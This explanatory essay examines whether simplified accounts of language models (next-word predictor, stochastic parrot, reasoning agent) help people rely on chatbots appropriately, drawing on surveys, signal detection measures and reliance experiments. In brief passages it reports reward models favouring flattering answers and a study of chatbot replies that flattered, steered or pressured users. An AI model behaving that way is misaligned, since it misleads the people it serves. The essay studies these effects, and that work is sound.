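# Do Simple Explanations of How Language Models Work Help People Rely on Them Well?

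## What counts as relying on a language model well?

Large language models are the computer programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most people who use one have heard a short explanation of what it is, such as that it just predicts the next word, that it is a "stochastic parrot", or that it reasons much as a person would. Teachers, journalists and companies offer these explanations partly in the hope that people will use the model more sensibly, believing it when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. Few experiments have directly tested whether the explanations have this effect. The effect is also easy to misjudge, because a user can grow more suspicious of a model, accept fewer of its mistakes, and still end up with worse answers.

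### From predictor to assistant

A language model does not handle words directly. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the words "The study found that", to take Barolo's example, it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and divide the rest among thousands of others. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

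$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token in position $t$, and everything to the right of the bar is the text that precedes it.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token. *RLP* (2025) traces this next-token objective back to Shannon in 1951 and still calls it the standard, though the paper proposes an addition to it. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text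 and runs the model again.

Pre-training produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

Developers therefore train it further. They show it instructions paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate. Then they ask people to choose between pairs of its answers, and reward it for giving the kind of answer people preferred. A smaller network often judges the answers by predicting which ones people would prefer, and *What Broke & Why* warns that this network can overrate padded or flattering answers. This matters for reliance because an answer people like may be wrong. For tasks with a checkable result, developers can instead use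 a program to test whether the sum is right or the code runs, and base the reward on that.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Many systems now write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before giving an answer. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other tools so that the models can carry out a task over many steps. These systems are usually called agents.

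### Three short explanations

Each popular explanation covers part of this process. "It just predicts the next word" describes the pre-training objective and the loop that produces text, but not how good the predictions can get or what it takes to make them. *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a university teaching page, treats excellent prediction as either understanding or an approximation of it, depending on one's point of view.

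Calling a language model a stochastic parrot is a stronger claim than saying that it predicts the next word, so one can accept the next-word explanation and still reject this one. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that the training data contain only the form of language, and that readers supply the coherence they think they find.

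The explanation of a model as a reasoning agent draws on chains of thought and goal-directed tool use, which came later, and describes them in the words people use for each other. Researchers dispute whether any of the three explanations is accurate enough to predict where models fail. How each affects users' behaviour is a separate question, and a false explanation could in principle have good effects.

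A simplified explanation of how a model works is different from a model's justification of a single answer. When a chatbot lists its reasons for recommending a treatment, those reasons concern that treatment, whereas a simplified explanation stays the same for every question. The explanation therefore cannot, on its own, show that one answer is worse than another. At best it gives the user a rule to apply to what they can see in an answer, such as that exact quotations should be checked. Much of the experimental research on "explanations" in AI studies justifications, such as highlighting the words that drove a classification, and its results do not necessarily apply to simplified explanations.

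The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted explanations of complicated systems into three stances. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. An explanation from the physical stance is that arithmetic on the model's weights gave that token the highest probability. From the design stance, the explanation is that the model's purpose is to answer questions. The intentional stance explains the answer through beliefs and aims, so the model knows the capital and is trying to help. Descriptions of a model as a next-word predictor or a stochastic parrot are closest to the physical stance, and descriptions of it as a reasoning agent are closest to the intentional stance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on these stances, with one short video about language models for each.

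In psychology, a mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to predict its behaviour. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, adopt a distinction that Kulesza and others drew in research on recommendation systems between functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which also cover how it works. A driver who can switch adaptive cruise control on and off has a functional model of it, while a driver who understands its operating logic has a structural one. Rismani and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who understand the logic are better at overriding the system's unsafe behaviour. People who offer simplified explanations of language models are in effect assuming that a little structural knowledge will help users in the same way.

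### Reliance, trust and the four outcomes

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, follow earlier work in defining reliance as an action rather than a feeling or an attitude. Trust, which is an attitude, often rises and falls with reliance, but someone short of time may adopt an answer without much trusting it, and someone who admires a system may still check everything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. So a finding that an explanation lowered trust does not show how people then used the answers.

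In the simplest setting the model gives an answer, the user accepts or rejects it, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

A user who rejects a wrong answer has avoided one error but still has to find the right answer, and may not.

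Acceptance can also overstate reliance, because a user who accepts advice may have given the same answer without it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the advice, then choose whether to revise. Researchers can then measure how often people with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. In a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer. These percentages describe different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other does not show which error did more damage.

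Real conversations are more complicated than either design. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, that its influence builds up over many turns, and that requests for advice on a career or a relationship have no correct answer to check against. Experiments on language models have mostly avoided these difficulties by using factual questions with two possible answers. Such questions make over-reliance measurable but leave out much of what people use these systems for.

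### Calibration and discrimination

A user is well calibrated if the model is right about as often as the user expects. Someone who expects 80 right answers in 100 and gets 80 is calibrated overall, but may still have no idea which 80 are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is logically separate from how much a person trusts the model overall.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two things numerically. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by counting the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. If $H$ and $F$ are the two rates, then

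$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The first quantity, d-prime, measures discrimination. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, whether that is always, never or on the toss of a coin. The second, the criterion, measures the general readiness to accept: negative for a user who tends to say yes, positive for one who tends to say no.

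The right criterion depends on how good the model is, how good the user is, and how serious mistakes are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same theory to tests of people's skill in checking AI work. It accordingly treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI advisers, mostly narrow classifiers rather than chatbots, were right 77% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the advice, they adopted the advice in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates imply a low d-prime (about 0.43), meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a strict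 criterion (about +0.63), meaning they were reluctant to adopt advice. In these data, people lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although over-reliance gets most of the public attention.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone has a 50% chance of getting any one of them right. Whenever the user rejects the model's answer, they use their own judgement instead. At first they accept 90% of the model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. After hearing an explanation of how language models work, they become warier and accept 75% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

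| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 12 |
| Questions the user gets right after rejecting the model | 7 | 14 |
| Final score out of 100 | 79 | 74 |
| d-prime | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Criterion | −0.90 | −0.46 |

The user now rejects two more wrong answers, but also twelve more right ones. Without the model's help, the user answers half of the questions in each group correctly, so the change gains one point and loses six. Roughly half of the damage comes from the user's stricter criterion for accepting answers, and the other half from being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report a success, because it fell from 70% to 60%.

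The user in the "before" column scores 79 and would have scored 80 by accepting every answer. By the usual count, though, this user's main fault is over-reliance, because they accept 14 wrong answers and reject 8 right ones. Someone with a d-prime of 0.76 who used the best possible criterion would accept about 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones, and would score just above 80.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the standard definition of appropriate reliance can lead to conflicting conclusions. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, even when the count of errors suggests that it relies too much. They instead define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would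 choose given the same information. They then divide the shortfall in performance into a loss from relying too much or too little overall and a loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. This approach seems better, although it requires more data than many experiments collect, including what each person would have answered alone.

In the example, the user's acceptance of right answers fell by 15 percentage points with the explanation, and acceptance of wrong ones fell by 10. This user loses half a point on average for each right answer newly rejected and gains half a point for each wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, the explanation helps only when $10(1-p) > 15p$, that is, when the model is right less than 40% of the time. A model that poor is worse than the user's own guesses, so the user would do better to ignore it.

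The threshold depends on the assumptions. For an expert who is right 90% of the time alone, the same change in behaviour would help whenever the model was right on less than about 86% of questions, though such an expert would do better not to consult an 80% model at all. With the explanation, the user accepts two fewer of the model's errors but makes seven more of their own, so the explanation would be worth having if a model error did more than three and a half times as much harm as a user error. That could be the case where the model's errors are strange or hard to reverse.

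The model's accuracy also affects how to interpret an experiment. Researchers commonly make half the answers wrong, as Chen and colleagues did when testing whether their videos changed reliance on a fictitious model. This gives them as many wrong answers to study as right ones, but it makes distrust look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model. For a user who is right half the time without help, a warning about a model that is also right half the time is useful if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the warning must reduce acceptance of wrong answers by more than four times as much as acceptance of right ones.

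A better explanation than the one above might take the user from accepting 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones to accepting 80% and 50%. Discrimination would improve from 0.76 to 0.84. In an experiment where half the model's answers are wrong, the user's score would rise from 55 to 57.5. But with the model that is right on 80 questions in 100, it would fall from 79 to 77.

For people who already hold a view, the half-and-half design is less artificial than it looks. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 77% of the time overall but only about 62% of the time when it contradicted the person's first answer. If researchers report both acceptance rates, anyone can calculate the score for a model of any accuracy, provided that people would treat a better model the same way, which they might not. Chen and colleagues concede that their mix of answers may not resemble the real world,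 and that the videos might have affected reliance differently if fewer of the responses had contradicted themselves. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

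## What do people already believe about how language models work?

The user in the worked example accepted most of the model's answers at first, and an explanation made them warier. How readily a real user accepts answers at first depends partly on what they already think the model is doing. When people hear that ChatGPT predicts the next word, some have to give up the belief that it looks up its answers, and others the belief that it is a thinking machine. People who had never wondered how it works have no such belief to give up.

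### A database, a script or a guess

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses their public dataset, reports that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought the AI follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. The next-word explanation, which the pollsters worded as "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", was chosen by 28%. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points.

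The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say that they did not know. Random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time, and 28% is hardly better. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reports a multiple-choice quiz from May of that year that did include a "not sure" option. In that quiz, 53% said they were not sure how large language models work, and 32% knew that the models produce answers from word patterns learned from internet text. The remaining 15% or so chose a wrong answer or gave none, far below the 72% who were wrong in the Searchlight survey. The questions differed in wording and were asked two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from the Searchlight survey's apparent lack of a "not sure" option.

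So the 45% who chose the database must include many people who had no firm view and picked the answer that sounded most sensible. They weren't guessing at random, or they would have picked the human writer just as often. But a belief formed on the spot to answer a pollster is presumably easier to change than one held for years. An explanation would mostly give these people an understanding they lacked.

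Using chatbots does not seem to teach people what chatbots do. Among regular users in the Searchlight data, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as everyone else. People with more education and people who used chatbots more did better on a separate question about how AI systems learn to write. On that question, 39% of the whole sample correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% said that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents leaned towards the programmers' rules, and the youngest adults were most often right. People can know that a model was trained on much of the internet and still conclude that it now looks things up in that text, which may be why knowing about training helps so little with the question about what chatbots do.

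Meanwhile, chatbots have become much more familiar. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 44% had heard a lot about AI chatbots, up from 28% in August 2024. Asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots in general or a particular brand, 8% named robots and science fiction, 6% generative AI and language models, and 3% search engines. These answers show what people associate with AI, but a person who thinks of ChatGPT first may still believe that it searches a database. The survey also found that 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, which is more than a third of the 49% who used them. In the terms that Rismani and colleagues adopt, many people have a functional mental model that satisfies them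 and little or no structural one.

### Knowing that it can be wrong

The Searchlight survey also asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up. About half (51%) knew. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions overwhelm the AI. The question tested whether people knew the term, and people can know that AI makes things up without knowing the word for it. The result therefore does not establish the claim in *How do people think AI works?* that the other half of the public does not know about these errors.

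In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults about AI's errors. The survey took place in October 2025, two months after Searchlight's. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, yet 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 53% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Two thirds disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Opinion was less settled on what causes the errors. Half disagreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth, 18% agreed, and 31% took neither side.

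If both surveys describe the same public, at least 19% of adults hold both the database belief (45%) and the expectation of error (74%). This counts against the blog post's suggestion that people who imagine a lookup will think they are getting verified facts. Some surely do, but plenty of databases contain mistakes, and people know it. Knowing that a confident answer may be wrong still doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

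### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works, then had them complete the sentence "AI is like...". Unlike a multiple-choice question, this format can reveal beliefs that the researchers hadn't thought of. They recruited 12,933 Americans through the survey platform Prolific, about a thousand in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group the metaphors by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into twenty.

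The most common comparisons were to a tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Assistants and robots each made up 8%, and libraries 5%. Search engines and libraries together made up 14%, so the idea of looking things up is much less common when people choose their own words than when a pollster offers it to them. Next-word prediction did not form a group. The closest group to a parrot was the mirror (4%), in which one participant compared AI to "an echo chamber".

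Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor automatically. To measure human-likeness, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "Teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they compared each metaphor with lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors of teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those of computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. At least until the summer of 2024, the public was moving from mechanical metaphors towards human ones.

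These scores are rough. One participant called AI a computer "predicting the next word" with no understanding, and the method rated this as warm but incompetent. It also rated "It grinds my gears" as warm. Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of metaphors than in any single case, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact percentages.

People's metaphors for AI were modestly related to how much they trusted it. "Brain" and "god" went with more trust and "thief" with less, and warm or competent metaphors generally went with more. Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of use and survey date explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the twenty metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores a further 6%. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot show whether metaphors affect behaviour, or whether using AI changes the metaphors. People also gave their metaphor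 just before answering the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers. Trust is an attitude, so these results don't show whether people who picture a brain accept more wrong answers than people who picture a calculator.

### Mixed accounts

Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. They are often partial, and people may act on them without putting them into words. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups on chatbots and found that laypeople build their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. A short explanation from a teacher or journalist adds to these sources, and people interpret it in light of them.

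The lookup theory appears in interviews as well as surveys. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) asked 19 users of ChatGPT and similar systems to explain, and in some cases draw, how the system produces a response. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds. Four treated the process as magic or a black box. Six, all with technical backgrounds, said that a single trained model generates each word in turn. The researchers label this last view "stochastic parrot", but their description includes only the next-word explanation, not the further claim that the words have no meaning for the model. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), several people who used a chatbot alongside a search engine also assumed that it was summarising the search results, which was a sensible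 guess with the results in front of them.

Many people hold more than one theory of how language models work. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about chatbot responses that flattered, steered or pressured the user. Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was merely predicting text. A third group accepted that it has no inner states but still described its answers in terms of care, desire or disappointment. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that even researchers can hold informal and technical accounts at the same time. Experience doesn't push people towards the mechanical view either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample credited ChatGPT with some degree of conscious experience,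 and frequent users did so more.

A person can therefore learn the next-word explanation, repeat it correctly in a quiz, and still respond to the chatbot as if it meant well. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who see intent in a chatbot may lower their guard as they would with a human persuader, and that people who see only text prediction may resist influence but miss subtle manipulation. They did not test this interpretation, and participants in their study judged responses chosen in advance instead of relying on a chatbot for a real decision. Participants' ratings of their own AI literacy were not clearly related to how often they noticed manipulation.

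### What each belief implies for reliance

A theory of how something works also implies how it can go wrong. The table shows what a person would expect if they reasoned consistently from each of three Searchlight answers.

| The chatbot... | Errors to expect | What would come as a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| looks answers up in a database | Gaps, outdated entries, the wrong record | A detailed answer with no record behind it |
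| follows a prewritten script | Stock replies that miss the point | A good answer to a question nobody foresaw |
| guesses likely next words | Plausible inventions | Reliable answers to long, difficult problems |

This is inference, because the Searchlight and Pew surveys asked people what they believed but did not observe whether they accepted right and wrong answers, and people often don't act on their beliefs. There is some evidence, though, that beliefs about a mechanism limit the failures people can imagine. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, two participants believed that ChatGPT used their messages only to judge the quality of its responses. They found it hard to see how their personal details could appear in an answer to someone else, which can happen if developers train a model on users' messages. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and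 Di Caro of how people reacted when ChatGPT produced nonsense. Users with a computing background or long experience took it for a machine error and carried on, while novices thought ChatGPT had done it of its own accord and found it uncanny. The two groups differed in more than their beliefs about ChatGPT, so those beliefs may not explain their different reactions.

People who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database are likely to misjudge specific details. Suppose a student asks for a source and the chatbot supplies an author, a journal, a year and page numbers. If the chatbot had searched a database, this detail would be good evidence that the source exists, because a failed search would have returned nothing or something vague. But it is weak evidence if the model is producing likely words, because a made-up reference can look exactly like a real one. The student may accept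 that chatbots make mistakes, and so be reasonably calibrated overall, but still trust the answers that most need checking. In signal detection terms, the database belief would harm discrimination (how well the student tells right answers from wrong ones) more than the criterion (how readily the student trusts answers in general).

Two things weaken this argument. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so the lookup theory is partly right about them, although the model still composes the answer and can misreport what the search found. People can also learn about a failure without having a theory of its cause. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study was suspicious of a list of references because ChatGPT had often given her links whose content did not match.

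Even so, the next-word explanation has an advantage over the database and the script, the beliefs that two thirds of Searchlight's respondents chose, because it gives people a reason to expect that a model will sometimes make things up in fluent prose. It is incomplete, since it leaves out the later training and the tools, and the last row of the table suggests that it could make people doubt answers that are right. People who already expect models to make things up, whether from experience or from the news, have less to learn from it, and it may only make them warier of all answers. An experiment that averages over both groups could find no effect even if the explanation helped one and harmed the other. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking beforehand what each person believed.

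## How well do people judge where a language model will be right?

Experiments can measure how well people predict a chatbot's mistakes, which surveys of their beliefs about chatbots do not. Some ask people to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, while others show them an answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. Participants in the experiments below received no lesson on how language models work beforehand, so the results provide a baseline that a simplified explanation has to improve on.

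### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a model on everything, so users try a few questions and generalize. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to generalize the human generalization function. It maps a model's answer to one question to a person's belief about whether the model will get another question right.

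To measure it, they asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, drawn from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. The tasks ranged from law and chemistry to tracking footballers' positions after they swap.

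In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs did not change people's estimates. For instance, people learn nothing about a language model's arithmetic from seeing it correctly answer a question about a television sitcom. So over seven rounds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

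These generalizations were fairly predictable. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs than to a pair that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A predictor given only whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which used the text of the questions, reached 0.81. People evidently share some rules of thumb, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to explain language models, because a shared mistake is easier to correct than many different ones.

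Some respondents gave their reasons. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." Another noted that "the LLM had a problem with an easy question". A third relied on the lookup theory from the surveys, expecting a straightforward answer because the model "has a database of regular and already answered questions". People were also more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% as estimated by BERT.

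### When a better model misleads

Vafa and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. The other also gets all the arithmetic right and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well as the first on any fixed test. But a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus may ask it all three kinds of question, and if these come up equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong. The user of the first model asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers.

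To see whether real models mislead people in this way, the researchers put 500 pairs of questions to eight models. They used BERT to estimate what a person would expect after seeing one answer, and scored that expectation against the other answer:

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's estimated belief that the model will be right, $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. With $\alpha = 1$, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. With $\alpha = 99$, it suits a user who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

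GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the relaxed user (0.569) but lowest for the cautious user (0.379), below even Alpaca, a far weaker model (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. This probably happens because a capable model gets more of the sample questions right, which raises expectations for all other questions, including those it will get wrong.

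These figures support a narrower claim than they seem to, though, which is that people foresaw GPT-4's errors no better than those of much weaker models. At the cautious setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that the simulated user gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of a right answer. The models differ by only one or two percentage points. The rescaling also removes GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes in total, and nobody in the study chose which questions to hand over. All eight models are now outdated, and newer models may not fail in the same ways. Llama-2, for example, computed an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which people who had seen the correct answer expected it to get right.

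### Expecting a machine to find hard what people find hard

A person who can't add fractions is unlikely to manage calculus, so a wrong answer to an easy question is useful evidence of what else they can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason the same way about AI. In their laboratory experiments, participants drew strong conclusions when the AI failed at tasks that humans find easy or succeeded at tasks that humans find hard. This distorted their beliefs about the AI's overall performance and could lead them to make poor decisions about whether to use it.

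In a small comparison that fits this account, Vafa and colleagues had people generalize from answers to school chemistry and logic questions without telling them which answers came from humans and which from a language model. Participants' higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the answers came from humans, but the relationship was much less clear when they came from the model. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

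The problem persists with newer models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe frontier models as "jagged", meaning that they perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. A user who decides what to check by how hard a question is for people will therefore check some correct answers to hard questions and accept some wrong answers to easy ones without checking.

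It is less certain whether people act on such expectations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people could use a generative AI to make diagrams, and the researchers planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Based on Dreyfuss and Raux's work, one would expect errors on easy diagrams to put people off more. Perhaps the difficulty of a diagram is harder to judge than that of a sum, or perhaps errors change people's beliefs about an AI more than their use of it.

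A more recent paper, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), tested how well people predict an AI's choices, though not whether its answers would be right. Participants made their own choices in economic problems about risk, patience, fairness and strategy, then predicted what a generative AI would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Each person's predictions also closely followed their own choices, so people seem to have based their predictions largely on what they would do themselves.

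### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Chatbot users usually see an answer before deciding whether to believe it, which should make it easier to judge whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much seeing the answer helps. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the main experiment, 122 people each read 40 of these answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

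The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own internal confidence, which users never see. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". They then calculated how far confidence departed from accuracy, for people and models alike, using the expected calibration error:

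$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\right|$$

The formula sorts all $N$ judgements into bands by confidence. For each band of $n_m$ judgements, it takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers. A person who is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3 in that band.

People's calibration error was much larger than the models' for all three systems. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. People's error with GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, and on the multiple-choice questions it was mostly overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who knew roughly how often GPT-3.5 was right on ordinary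 questions would have looked overconfident on these.

That objection has less force against the discrimination gap, which is the difference in AUC between the models and people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence and between 0.59 and 0.60 for people's ratings. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a d-prime of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for people. So the models' internal confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful, but people got little of it from the models' explanations.

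People were using the wrong cues. With another 179 participants, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. People were more confident in answers with short explanations (24 to 34 words) than in bare answers, and more confident still when the explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words). But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare answers (AUC 0.57). How sure the model sounded also affected people's confidence, and when the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

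In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The models were right on about half of all the questions, so participants tended to disagree where the model was more likely to be wrong, but they often replaced its wrong answer with another wrong one. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were no better than the others at judging the model's answers.

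GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o are well behind current models, so their accuracy is only of historical interest. But the effect of length depends on how readers respond, and there is no obvious reason why better models would have removed it.

### Adopting the assistant's answer

These participants had to read the model's answer and rate it. People who can choose how much to check might check more, or not at all. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people that choice in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions were seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to make a wrong answer come to mind quickly. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten seems right.

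An assistant based on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always confidently and with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not.

People with the assistant consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

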